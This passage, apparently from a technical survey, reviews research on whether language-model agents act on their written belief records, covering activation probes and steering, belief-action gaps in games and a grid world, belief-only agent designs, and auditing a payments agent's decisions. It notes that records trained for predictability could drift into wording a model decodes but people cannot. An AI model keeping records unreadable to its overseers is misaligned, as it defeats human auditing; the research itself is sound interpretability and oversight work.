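A model can also use what it learned in training instead of the text it received. Suppose a country raises its sales tax from 20% to 22%, and a tax tool returns the new rate. The payments agent has to pay an invoice of 1,000 euros before tax. If it pays 1,200 euros instead of 1,220, it probably used the old rate from its training, and neither its belief store nor the tool output would explain the amount.

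An agent is sometimes right to override a tool. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) lists several reasons why a tool and a model may disagree: the tool's information may be out of date or wrong, or the model may have chosen the wrong tool or misread its output. If the tax tool returned 220% because of a misplaced decimal point, the agent should reject that figure.

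In the tests by Varlamov and colleagues, small models mostly followed the tool rather than overriding it, even when they had answered correctly without it. When their own answer and the tool's output were both wrong, the four instruction-trained models still repeated the tool's answer in 78.4 to 86.0% of cases.

Further training could make the models more sceptical of wrong tools, but it sometimes made them much less likely to follow correct ones. After training on examples of the correct response, Mistral-7B kept its own correct answer against a wrong tool in 53.4% of cases, up from 10.9%. But it had largely learned to distrust tools in general, and it followed a correct tool in only 57.9% of cases, down from 86.0%. Llama-3.1-8B did better, keeping its correct answers in 31.6% of cases, up from 17.1%, while following correct tools almost as often as before.

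Telling a model to use only the supplied text does not fully prevent the problem. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that on tasks requiring factual knowledge, every model tested did worse when the text contradicted what it had learned, even if the task called for an answer from the text alone. A surprising but correct tool output, such as a new tax rate, creates this kind of conflict.

The sufficiency test cannot find these cases, because deleting the history does not change the model's weights. A tester can find them with a method like that of Varlamov and colleagues, first asking the model for the tax rate without the tool, then having the tool return several different rates and checking the payment each time. If the agent pays 1,200 euros whatever the tool returns, and no other text in its context gives the rate, the 20% rate must have come from training.

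## Beliefs decoded from the model's activations

The influence and sufficiency tests change a model's input text and compare the resulting actions. Researchers who have the model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing its context. Anything in the context that affects the action must do so through these numbers. A probe is a simple predictor that estimates a particular fact from them. Its estimate, called the decoded belief, can differ from both the agent's written record and its stated belief, which is the answer the model gives when asked.

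### How a probe works

To build a probe for the payments agent, a researcher could collect a few thousand past cases in which the company knows whether the invoice was paid. She would run the model on each context, stop it just before it chose an action, and save the activations from one layer at the last token. Each case then consists of a list h of several thousand numbers and a label, "paid" or "unpaid". A linear probe multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

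P(paid) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels and leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on cases she kept out of training. If it gets 95% of them right, the activations contain enough information to predict the invoice's status with a weighted sum.

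A more flexible probe might reach the same accuracy by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. Because these labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label.

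| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The neural network probe did almost as well on random labels as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. This is one reason researchers often prefer linear probes, although the linear probe also memorised many of the random labels.

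A probe can also rely on something correlated with the fact. For example, if most of the paid invoices in the training cases are old, the probe may be detecting the date. Another probe might detect only how far into the text an activation occurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this by training a second probe after shuffling the real labels among activations at the same position.

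Even a probe that passes these checks doesn't show that the model uses the fact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, notes that later layers may not use information that a probe can decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from the activations for parts of the image that contained objects, but replacing those activations didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

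In language models also, information that a probe can decode may have little effect on the model's predictions. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed information from a model's activations and found that a probe's accuracy in decoding it did not indicate how much its removal would affect the model's predictions. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probes could often decode a concept's broader category from Qwen3 14B's activations, but changing the activations along the decoded direction only weakly affected the words the model predicted.

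If a probe decodes "paid" from the payments agent's activations on Thursday, the ledger entry has probably left a trace at that layer. To find out whether that trace prevents the payment, the researcher has to change the activations and see what the agent does.

### Decoded and stated beliefs in three games

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared decoded beliefs, stated beliefs and actions in games, where the researchers know the facts that are hidden from the players. They used three kinds:

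- In repeated two-player games, both players choose A or B at the same time. The prompt gives the payoffs and all earlier moves, but not the fixed probability with which the opponent chooses A.
- In a version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds.
- In The Chameleon, every player except one knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and the group then votes on who the uninformed player, the chameleon, is.

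The main tests used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, which had to give their moves without writing any reasoning first. The researchers trained linear probes on activations at the last token of the prompt. Separately, they gave the model the same context and asked it about the hidden fact.

The decoded beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones about the opponent's strategy, the opponent's card, the identity of the chameleon, and the game's Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on by changing only their own). The stated beliefs were more accurate in the fifth setting, the secret word, where the researchers had no trained probe and instead measured how closely the activations matched the model's own representation of each candidate word.

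The probes have an advantage in this comparison because they learned from up to 2,600 labelled games, while the model received no examples. If the opponent has played once and chosen A, and all strategies were equally likely at the start, the coin-toss formula (k + 1) / (n + 2) gives a 67% chance of another A. A probe can learn to make this kind of cautious estimate from its training games. But the researchers asked the model for the opponent's "most likely policy", and 100% A is a reasonable answer to that question. Some of the difference in this setting may therefore come from the probes' training and the wording of the question.

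Sobotka and colleagues also checked whether the probe was computing the hidden facts itself. For Llama 3.1 70B, they compared the probe with a linear predictor trained directly on the information in the prompt, including every past move and payoff. The predictor did nearly as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy, which is close to a simple count of past moves. It did no better than chance on the Nash equilibrium or on which of two types the opponent was, while the probe did much better. A weighted sum of the raw information can't produce those two answers, so the model must have done a good part of the calculation. The probe might still be combining several intermediate results that the model never combines.

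A model could play well even when the beliefs decoded from its activations were often wrong. In one set of games, the prompt described two possible types of opponent. When it gave each type's strategy, probes on the larger models identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time. When the model had to derive the strategies from the payoffs, the probes were much less accurate, sometimes close to chance. Yet in a version of the test that included the payoffs in both conditions, Llama chose the best action 94% of the time when it had to derive the strategies, more often than when it was given them. The researchers suggest that Llama may have chosen directly from the past moves and payoffs, without first representing the opponent's type.

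### Acting on the decoded belief

To measure how well the models used the available information, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best action given the decoded belief. Suppose A pays 8 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while B always pays 4. If the decoded probability of the opponent playing A is 70%, A has an expected payoff of

0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2

Always choosing A would earn an average of 6.2 points a round, compared with 5.3 for a model that chose A only 60% of the time.

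In the repeated games, acting optimally on the decoded belief would have improved the expected payoff in about 95% of cases. Some of these gains may be tiny, since a model that chooses the better action with 98% probability still does slightly worse than one that always chooses it. But the average loss was large, as Llama achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, and acting on its decoded beliefs would have recovered 96.2% of the remainder.

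However, some of these losses have causes other than a failure to act on a belief about the opponent. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, and in about half of all such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. Their sample prompt describes one of these games, in which B gives 9.6 or 7.9 points and A gives 4.2 or 4.4. A model that chooses A there has failed to compare the payoffs, and a better belief about the opponent would not help. Llama also favoured the letter A. It often gave the best action a probability above 90% when that action was called A, and a much lower one when it was called B. It still favoured A when the researchers listed B first.

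A more direct test of use is to change the decoded belief. The researchers did this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations:

h′ = h + αw

The researchers then checked whether the model's action probabilities moved towards those it produced when the new belief was true. In the repeated games, the probabilities moved that way in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The results were close to chance in The Chameleon and, for gpt-oss 20B, in poker.

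If steering along w has only a weak effect, the model may make little use of the belief, or w may be the wrong direction to push. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that the features most closely aligned with a truthfulness probe's weights need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour. Sobotka and colleagues accept that the model may act on a richer representation that overlaps only partly with w. They still call this a belief-action gap, because the model did not fully use accurate information that was available when it chose.

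Finally, they wrote the decoded belief into the prompt. This changed the models' action probabilities considerably and reduced their preference for the letter A, but it did not consistently raise payoffs. So a correct belief in the context can strongly affect a model without improving its play.

### Splitting regret into two parts

Okcu and colleagues studied a similar gap in the grid world where a model three times correctly reported a wall and walked into it anyway. The agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid with 39 open cells. At every step it receives a map of the whole grid, including its own position. The main analysis covers 3,194 decisions from 200 runs by gpt-oss-20b.

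The researchers trained probes for the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, and combined the results into a probability q(s) for each possible state s. The position probe was a neural network, so it could have worked out some of the position itself instead of only reading it from the activations. The researchers also used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what the agent was trying to achieve. This method assigns values to states so that the agent's actual moves tend to lead to states with high values.

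Let V(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s. The agent's expected regret is the value it loses, on average, compared with someone who knows the state before choosing:

Δ = E[max V(s, a′)] − E[V(s, a)]

Here a is the action the agent took, the maximum is over every available action a′, and E is an average over states weighted by q(s). An agent that doesn't know the state can at best choose the action with the highest average value, max E[V(s, a′)]. Subtracting and adding that quantity splits the regret into two parts, Δ = R + I, where

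R = max E[V(s, a′)] − E[V(s, a)]

I = E[max V(s, a′)] − max E[V(s, a′)]

R is the belief-action gap, the loss from not choosing the best action given the belief. I is the value of information, the further gain from learning the true state before choosing.

In an invented example, paying an open invoice is worth 10, paying one that is already paid is worth −20, and waiting is worth 0. If the decoded probability that the invoice is open is 90%, paying has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Someone who could check first would pay only if the invoice was open, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

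| Decoded probability of "open" | Action | Gap R | Value of information I | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Wait | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| 70% | Wait | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 70% | Pay | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Okcu and colleagues calculated these quantities before and after the model's written reasoning. For the earlier measurement, they forced the model to choose an action immediately.

| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
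|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of information I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

The gap fell although the decoded belief became less certain. On states the probes had not seen in training, the position probe found the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. The model's position was still on the map in its context, so this drop doesn't mean that the model had lost track of it. The later probe used the last three tokens of the reasoning, where the model was about to write its move and perhaps no longer needed its exact position.

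Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the actions more consistent with the decoded beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. They may be right, but the gap can also shrink when the beliefs become less certain. In the first two rows of the invoice example, the agent takes the same action, and R falls from 7 to 1 only because the less certain belief makes the two possible actions look more alike. The averages don't show how much of the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 came from better choices and how much from less certain beliefs.

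The values are also uncertain. The researchers estimated them separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be on quite the same scale. The estimates predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves on new states before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves.

### Changing the reasoning or changing the activations

The same researchers found that the model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through its reasoning text. In a smaller set of decisions, they also asked the model six questions about its surroundings after each sentence, such as whether there was a wall to its left. The preferred move changed 682 times, and at least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. The changes in preference therefore usually didn't come from corrections to these stated beliefs.

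The reasoning text had a large effect on the move. In 396 tests, the researchers gave the model the map from one decision and part of its reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. The model then assigned an average probability of 60 to 67% to the move that belonged to the reasoning and 13 to 17% to the move that belonged to the map. Adding one sentence recommending the second-choice move always changed the model's preference when the probability of the move it eventually made was below 70%, and did so 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

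Changing the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited them at up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning, where a probe could predict how settled the model's choice was. Steering towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with ones from another decision produced the intended move in at most 20.8% of cases.

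These numbers don't show that text matters more than activations, since text can affect the model only by changing its activations. The added sentence named the move to make, while the activation edits covered only a few tokens and left the rest of the reasoning in the context, where the model could still use it. The probe at that site also predicted how settled the choice was rather than which move the model would choose, so that site was not necessarily a good place to change the move. Still, someone who wants to change an agent's decision will usually find it easier to edit its text than its activations.

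### Beliefs inferred from behaviour

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, reach a more favourable conclusion about stated beliefs without looking at activations. They ask whether one number per case can explain many of a model's answers. If a model acts as though a patient has a 30% chance of kidney disease, that number should predict whether the model recommends a test, which bets it accepts and what probability it states.

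The researchers collected 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a social deduction game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked the model 16 questions about each case, each in a separate context. Three required a probability estimate and 13 required a decision. Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. For example, the model might be told to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as an unnecessary test, or to consider a bet that would win 2 points or lose 1. In all three versions, the best choice is to act if the probability is above one third.

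The number that is supposed to explain the answers, z, is a latent variable, meaning that researchers infer it from its effects. For a yes-or-no decision j, the model's chance of saying yes is

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z)

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), and βⱼ is positive, so that a higher z always makes a yes more likely. The constants αⱼ and βⱼ are the same for every case and determine how high z must be before the model is more likely to say yes than no. A stated probability is a noisy reading centred on z. Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

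When the most capable of the nine models answered a question differently in two cases, the predictions put the cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's stated probability alone provided more than 90% of the above-chance accuracy that all its other answers provided together. Weaker models were less predictable, and their decisions depended more on the wording. Adding a second latent number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

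Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, used a kind of sufficiency test to check whether a model's stated probability of a disease contains everything the model uses to judge the diagnosis. If it does, also knowing the model's decision should not improve predictions of the true diagnosis. The decision did improve them in all 16 combinations of models and medical tasks, so the stated probabilities were incomplete. They were only slightly incomplete for the stronger models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, where adding the decision reduced the average prediction error by 5 to 6%, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

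### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers mean by a belief. Sobotka and colleagues treat it as the most accurate estimate of a hidden fact that a linear probe can extract, while Smolin and Wilder treat it as the number that best predicts the model's answers. Suppose a model answers that an invoice is 60% likely to be open and consistently acts on that figure, while a probe on its activations correctly gives 90%. Smolin and Wilder's method would correctly find a coherent belief, and the probe would correctly find better information that the model had not used.

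The studies also use different standards for whether a model acts on a belief. Sobotka and colleagues compare the model's choice with the best one, while Smolin and Wilder's main results measure whether the choice is predictable. If a model is told to screen patients above 33% but reliably screens only those above 50%, the constants αⱼ and βⱼ absorb the error and the prediction remains accurate. This difference matters because Sobotka and colleagues found that the open-weight models also failed to act optimally on their stated beliefs, and the difference between decoded and inferred beliefs could not explain that failure.

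Reasoning is probably another large part of the explanation. Smolin and Wilder's prompts asked for reasoning before each answer, while Sobotka and colleagues did not allow it in their main experiments. When they let GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason, the stated beliefs were generally much more accurate and the preference for particular letters mostly disappeared.

Differences between models also matter. Both studies included Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, but Smolin and Wilder's strongest results came from more capable models. Sobotka and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, and acting on its stated belief would have improved its payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games. The figure rose to 28.1% with three actions, so the difficulty of the task matters as well. Smolin and Wilder mostly asked for a single yes-or-no decision about one unknown, which is simpler than comparing several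 payoffs.

Whether asking a model works better than probing it depends on the task. On 15 positions in the grid world, gpt-oss-20b correctly answered every question about whether a neighbouring cell was blocked, while probes were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction. The model could look up the answer in the map in its context. Probes did better when the model had to work out a hidden strategy or card. Using both methods on the same models and tasks, with and without reasoning, would show how much each of these differences matters.

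### What this means for written records

None of these studies tested a belief store. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) comes closer to the subject. It uses probes to predict when an agent is about to need its memory, but it does not compare the contents of records with decoded beliefs.

An agent's record is a stated belief, and the results from the games suggest that it can be less accurate than the information in the model's activations at the time, particularly if the agent writes it without reasoning. The results from Smolin and Wilder suggest that a capable model's written probability can be a good guide to its decisions about the same evidence. But they always asked for the probability and the decision on the same case. The payments agent, by contrast, wrote "unpaid" on Monday and decided on Thursday with new evidence in its context.

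An agent's belief can change with its reasoning, even when the evidence stays the same. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and state a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If an agent saves only its conclusion and reasons again before acting, it may well act on a different probability from the one it recorded.

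A probe could help explain such differences, but it needs labelled cases and access to the model's activations, which companies that sell access to closed models generally do not provide. It is also most informative alongside an influence test. For example, a researcher with a reliable probe for invoice status could change the agent's record from "unpaid" to "paid".

| Decoded belief | Payment decision | Likely explanation |
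|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The record may affect the decision through the decoded belief |
| Changes | Stays the same | The model registers the record, but something else settles the decision |
| Stays the same | Changes | The record affects the decision in a way the probe does not detect |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Other information, such as a ledger entry, probably outweighs the record |

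If both change, the researcher can then keep the new record and steer the activations back towards "unpaid". If the agent then pays, that is good evidence that the record affected the agent's action by changing the decoded belief.

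## Agents that act from the belief record alone

Designers can limit how much a model acts on information outside its belief record by withholding most of that information from the start. Influence tests and probes, by contrast, are ways to look for such information in finished agents. In the textbook approach to acting under uncertainty, an agent first updates its belief and then chooses an action from the belief alone. Murphy contrasts this with the forecasting agent, which does both in one response and normally has its full history in the context.

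### Updating and acting in separate calls

Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, built an agent that follows the textbook approach. (They first described it in December 2025 and have since revised the paper.) The harness calls the model twice at every step. In the first call, the model reads the instructions, the old record, the last action and its result, and writes a new record:

b′ ~ π(b′ | i, b, a, o′; θ)

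In the second call, it chooses the next action from the new record:

a′ ~ π(a′ | i, b′; θ)

Each call also includes a short prompt for its task. The harness leaves a and o′ out of the second call, so the interaction history can affect the next action only through b′. If the payments agent worked this way, the call that decides whether to pay would not receive the ledger entry "Invoice 4417: paid, Wednesday". The agent would skip the payment if the first call had changed the record to "paid", and would probably pay again if it hadn't.

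One of the test environments is Wordle, in which the player has six tries to guess a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right. In one game the secret word was GUARD. After the first guess, the record excluded C, O, N and Y and listed R as in the word but not in second place. The model guessed STARE from this record. The feedback confirmed A in third place and R in fourth, and ruled out S, T and E. The update call added this feedback to the record, and the next call received the updated record but no list of earlier guesses.

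Lidayan and colleagues compared three conditions:

| Condition | What the model reads when it chooses an action |
|---|---|
| Full history | The instructions and all earlier actions and results |
| Belief and history | The same, plus the current belief record |
| Belief only (ABBEL) | The instructions and the current belief record |

Comparing success rates in the last two rows gives a rough sufficiency test.

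The researchers used 40 tasks from each of six environments: Wordle, the code-breaking game Mastermind, Twenty Questions, guessing a city, solving a murder and diagnosing a customer's technical problem. Compared with using the full history, acting from the belief alone lowered success by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini did as well or better with the belief alone in most environments, and with only 40 tasks per environment, its 17% loss could be due to chance. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well lose less.

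Gemini solved many more murders without its history in context. When it had the history, it tended to keep collecting clues until it ran out of steps.

Adding a belief record to the full history rarely helped and sometimes hurt performance considerably. DeepSeek R1 often ignored the record and worked everything out again from the history. In one Wordle game, the record already contained the pattern S_ART, but R1 still wrote a long, confused passage about its two earlier guesses before arriving at the same pattern. Given only the record, R1 used 62% fewer reasoning tokens to choose an action in environments where its success rate was about the same.

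### Omissions, faulty updates and invented memories

Some losses came from information the agent never wrote down. When a customer answered "I'm not sure", the agent sometimes left its record unchanged because it had learned nothing about the fault. On the next call, the agent received the same text and asked the same question again. An agent with access to its history would usually have noticed the repetition.

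Other losses came from mistakes in updating the belief record. In Mastermind, the player guesses a four-digit code and learns only how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the code but misplaced. Models sometimes wrongly assumed that a code could not repeat a digit. Once such a mistake is in the record, later updates build on it.

The oddest errors were memories of things that had not happened. In one Mastermind game, the secret code was 4518. R1 guessed 4517 from its record of the codes that were still possible, and was told that three digits were in the right place and none were misplaced. Only three codes on its list fitted that result: 4518, 4527 and 4537. While updating the record, R1 "recalled" the result of a guess it had never made and concluded from it that the last digit was 7. It therefore removed the correct code and kept only 4527 and 4537.

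An auditor who read that record would correctly predict that R1's next guess would be one of those two codes, but both the record and the guess would be wrong. R1 could still discover the error when new feedback contradicted the record, but only after losing turns. With the history in its context, it could have checked the supposed guess immediately.

### Training a model to write better records

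Lidayan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training makes the behaviour from its better attempts more likely. Task success is a weak training signal because it doesn't show which of many updates to the belief record went wrong, so they added belief grading. At each update, the model writes more than one version of the record from the same context, a program grades the versions, and training favours the better one. After a very poor record, the program stops grading that attempt so that it doesn't penalise later records for an inherited mistake.

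In a three-character version of Wordle, the program could work out exactly which characters were still possible in each position. A belief record got a grade of 1 if it matched those possibilities and 0 otherwise. A trained model with 7 billion weights averaged 9.0 wrong guesses with this grading, compared with 10.8 without it and 9.7 with the full history. The difference between 9.0 and 9.7 could be due to chance, but the agent with graded beliefs needed 60% less memory.

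Most tasks have no such exact answer. For these, the researchers graded a record by how well the model could use it to predict the latest result:

grade(b′) = log π(o′ | i, b, a, b′; θ)

Suppose the ledger returns "Invoice 4417: paid, Wednesday". A record with the invoice number, the status and the day makes that output easy to predict, while "Checked the ledger" does not. By Bayes' rule, the part of the grade that depends on the new record is

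log π(b′ | i, b, a, o′; θ) − log π(b′ | i, b, a; θ)

so a record scores well if the model is likely to write it after seeing the result and unlikely to write it otherwise.

They tested this in a collaborative coding task. The agent receives a vague description of a Python function, can ask a simulated user up to ten questions, and then submits code that must pass ten hidden tests.

| Trained agent | Tests passed | Tasks with all tests passed | Peak tokens |
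|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 51.9% | 39.3% | 1,408 |
| Belief only | 45.5% | 31.4% | 420 |
| Belief only, with grading | 47.9% | 35.6% | 601 |

In the headline result, grading reduced the gap from 21% to 8%. The final figures show a smaller improvement, from 12% to 8% in tests passed and from 20% to 9% in tasks with all tests passed. Grading also halved the training needed. The records became longer, as one would expect from a grade that rewards keeping details whether or not they turn out to be useful.

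A weakness of this method is that the same model writes the record and makes the prediction, so a record can get a high grade with wording that the model can decode but a person can't. The published examples are still in ordinary English, but the grading doesn't require it.

Some records had the opposite problem and grew too long. In Twenty Questions, Gemini simply added each answer to a list. To discourage this, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward:

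penalty = k × max(0, L − 400)

where L is the length in tokens of the longest record in an attempt and k is a small constant. They tried it on a task in which the agent searches a database to answer a list of questions. With 16 questions, the agent with the penalty answered 3.45 correctly, compared with 3.63 for an agent with the full history, and its peak memory use was 13 times lower. With eight questions the cost was clearer, at 2.13 correct answers against 2.69.

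One of these shortened records also names the wrong building. The question was whether the building at 200 West Street is taller than the one at 888 7th Avenue, but the record compares 888 7th Avenue with a building at "110 West 7th Street". The agent might notice the mismatch because it still has the question in its instructions. However, it no longer has the search result and would have to search again to find out which building the result described.

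### Three related designs

Other researchers have built agents on similar lines, although most of them let the acting model read a little more than the record.

| Design | What the model reads when it acts | Success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-BRACE | The goal, a list of claims with certainty labels, and the latest observation | 79.3% across three text games | 74.0% for a trained agent with the full history |
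| PABU | The goal, the current stage, the latest and saved observations, and the available and attempted actions | 81.0% across eight environments | 65.4% for the best earlier agent |
| Belief-State Engine | A fixed description of the task and a probability for each possible state | 95% of 40 games | 80% for an agent with a written belief |

**Agent-BRACE** trains two copies of a model together. One writes the beliefs, which must not include plans or intentions, and the other chooses the actions. Singh and colleagues rewarded the first copy partly for the accuracy of its claims, as judged by a third model. The figures in the table are for a model with 4 billion weights. With a 3-billion-weight model, Agent-BRACE succeeded in 72.8% of games, compared with 58.3% for the full-history agent. But in a cooking game, the larger model did better with its full history (75.5%) than with Agent-BRACE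 (69.0%).

The certainty labels seem to matter. When Singh and colleagues reduced the seven labels to "confirmed" and "unknown", average success fell from 79.3% to 65.3% with the larger model and from 72.8% to 68.3% with the smaller one. Rewarding the larger model for accurate and up-to-date claims helped its performance in two games but hurt it in a third. Without that reward, success fell from 88% to 72% in one game and from 81% to 72% in another, but rose from 69% to 82% in the cooking game.

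**PABU** keeps selected pieces of the history instead of summarising all of it. In a single call, the model decides whether to save the last observation, names the current stage of the task (such as "find the knife") and chooses an action. The harness keeps a list of the actions the agent has tried during that stage.

Much of PABU's advantage probably comes from better training examples. In a test on ALFWorld's household tasks, a small model given its full history succeeded in 48.5% of tasks after ordinary training and 84.5% after training on examples that skipped unnecessary actions. Replacing the history with PABU's record raised this to 90.0%. The record therefore accounts for 5.5 points of the 41.5-point gain, and dropping the history did not lower the success rate.

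*PABU* also reports results for models trained without parts of the record. In Wordle, success fell from 40% to 4% without the saved observations and to 0% without the list of earlier guesses. In ALFWorld, removing the saved observations had little effect on success, while removing the list of attempted actions lowered it from 89.5% to 75.0%. A designer who decides in advance what the record should contain therefore needs to know the task well.

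**The Belief-State Engine** has an ordinary program calculate the belief. The program needs to know T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a changes state s into s′, and Z(o′ | s′, a), the chance of observing o′ in the new state. It then computes

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o′ | s′, a) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where the sum covers all the old states, and scales the results so that they add up to 1. The language model sees only these probabilities and a fixed description of the task.

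The main test is a classic puzzle with a tiger behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After one reading, opening the door that seems safe is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. After two matching readings, the probability that the door is safe rises to 97% and the value of opening it to about +6.7, so listening again is better than opening a door after one reading.

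GPT-4o with the Belief-State Engine usually did, and opened the right door in 38 of 40 games. GPT-4o with a written belief always opened a door after the first reading and was right in 32 games, the same number as with no belief. But when the researchers reran the Belief-State Engine with the same settings, it was right in only 21 of 25 games, so its advantage may be smaller than the first run suggested. In a second test, on a simulated network of six machines, the differences in score could easily have been due to chance.

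The abstract of *Belief-State Engine* describes comparisons with six other methods and ten variations of the design, but the researchers had the resources to run only two of the comparisons and three of the variations. They did not test the variation that adds recent history to the prompt, which would have been the most direct test of the central idea. The method also requires someone to supply T and Z and to list every state. Thirty invoices that are each paid or unpaid have more than a billion combinations, although a designer could often track each invoice separately.

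### Information that still bypasses the record

Whenever the acting model sees the latest observation, it can use that observation without relying on the record. In the tiger puzzle, the researchers measured a belief of 50% for each door in every game played by the agent with a written belief. On that belief, opening a door would have an expected value of −45 points, yet the agent opened one immediately and was right 80% of the time. It must have used the latest observation, which was in the same prompt. However, the researchers counted any belief they could not convert into numbers as 50%, so the text itself may have been more informative than the measurement. Agent-BRACE and PABU also allow the latest observation to bypass the record.

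Agents in all of these designs can use knowledge from training, because the weights θ are in both of ABBEL's equations. A Wordle record contains letters and positions, and the model supplies the English words. In a published PABU example, an agent must clean a knife and put it on the dining table. Its record lists the drawers and cabinets it has already tried and contains no saved observations. The agent goes to the dining table next, although nothing in the record suggests the knife is there. It may have learned in training that knives are often on tables, or it may have reacted to the goal's mention of the table.

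The model can also disregard part of the record, since ABBEL guarantees only that every line of b′ is in the context. Finding out whether a line affects the action still requires an influence test, but the test is easier to interpret here because the history contains no second copy of the same fact.

A mismatch can also come from comparing a decision with the wrong version of the record. Lidayan and colleagues print a Wordle record next to R1's reasoning for its third guess. The record excludes H and V and gives N as the last letter, while R1 treats H and V as possible and the last letter as unknown. The record covers 11 different letters, but two guesses can test at most ten, so it probably dates from after the third guess. R1 may not have had those three facts when it chose that guess.

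Finally, a person may understand the wording differently from the model. In Agent-BRACE, claims labelled "confirmed" were true at least 95% of the time, so a reader can trust that label. But claims labelled "unknown" were true 68% of the time in early steps and 54% in later ones. Singh and colleagues score "unknown" as a probability of about zero, although their instructions define it as "no evidence", which most people would not read as "almost certainly false". Partly for this reason, the beliefs scored poorly. Their average Brier score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 during a game, which is still worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored. The acting model may have learned what "unknown" tends to mean in practice, but a human reader has no easy way to learn this.

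### The price of a readable record

In the earlier credit-note example, an agent that acted from its record alone would probably pay the bill, because the record leaves out the supplier's email. An auditor could easily explain the payment, but the company should have held it back.

How much performance an agent loses by acting from its belief record alone depends heavily on training. Untrained models sometimes lost half or more of their successes, while trained agents came close to the full-history results in several tasks and exceeded them in a few. Most of those tasks are short games and puzzles, and Lidayan and colleagues tested nothing longer than 20 steps. An agent that handles invoices for months would update its record thousands of times and could lose information at each update.

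The harness can keep a complete log without showing it to the model. People can then check the belief record against the history afterwards, though the model can't do so before it acts. Letting the model consult the log when something looks wrong would probably have prevented the Mastermind error, but the history could then influence the action without passing through the belief record. The formal guarantee in the Belief-State Engine also fails as soon as the model sees the raw history.

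A designer could have the harness refetch the ledger entry and update the record before every payment. A wrong "unpaid" would then usually be corrected at the next check. This would not recover the supplier's email, because the ledger doesn't contain it.

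## Auditing decisions against recorded beliefs

In an earlier example, the payments agent paid invoice 4417 a second time on Friday. Its store contained both Monday's "unpaid" and Thursday's "paid", but the harness passed only Monday's line to the model. If the finance manager notices the double payment a month later and asks an auditor to explain it, the auditor will find both lines in the store but nothing there to show which one the model received.

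### What the auditor needs

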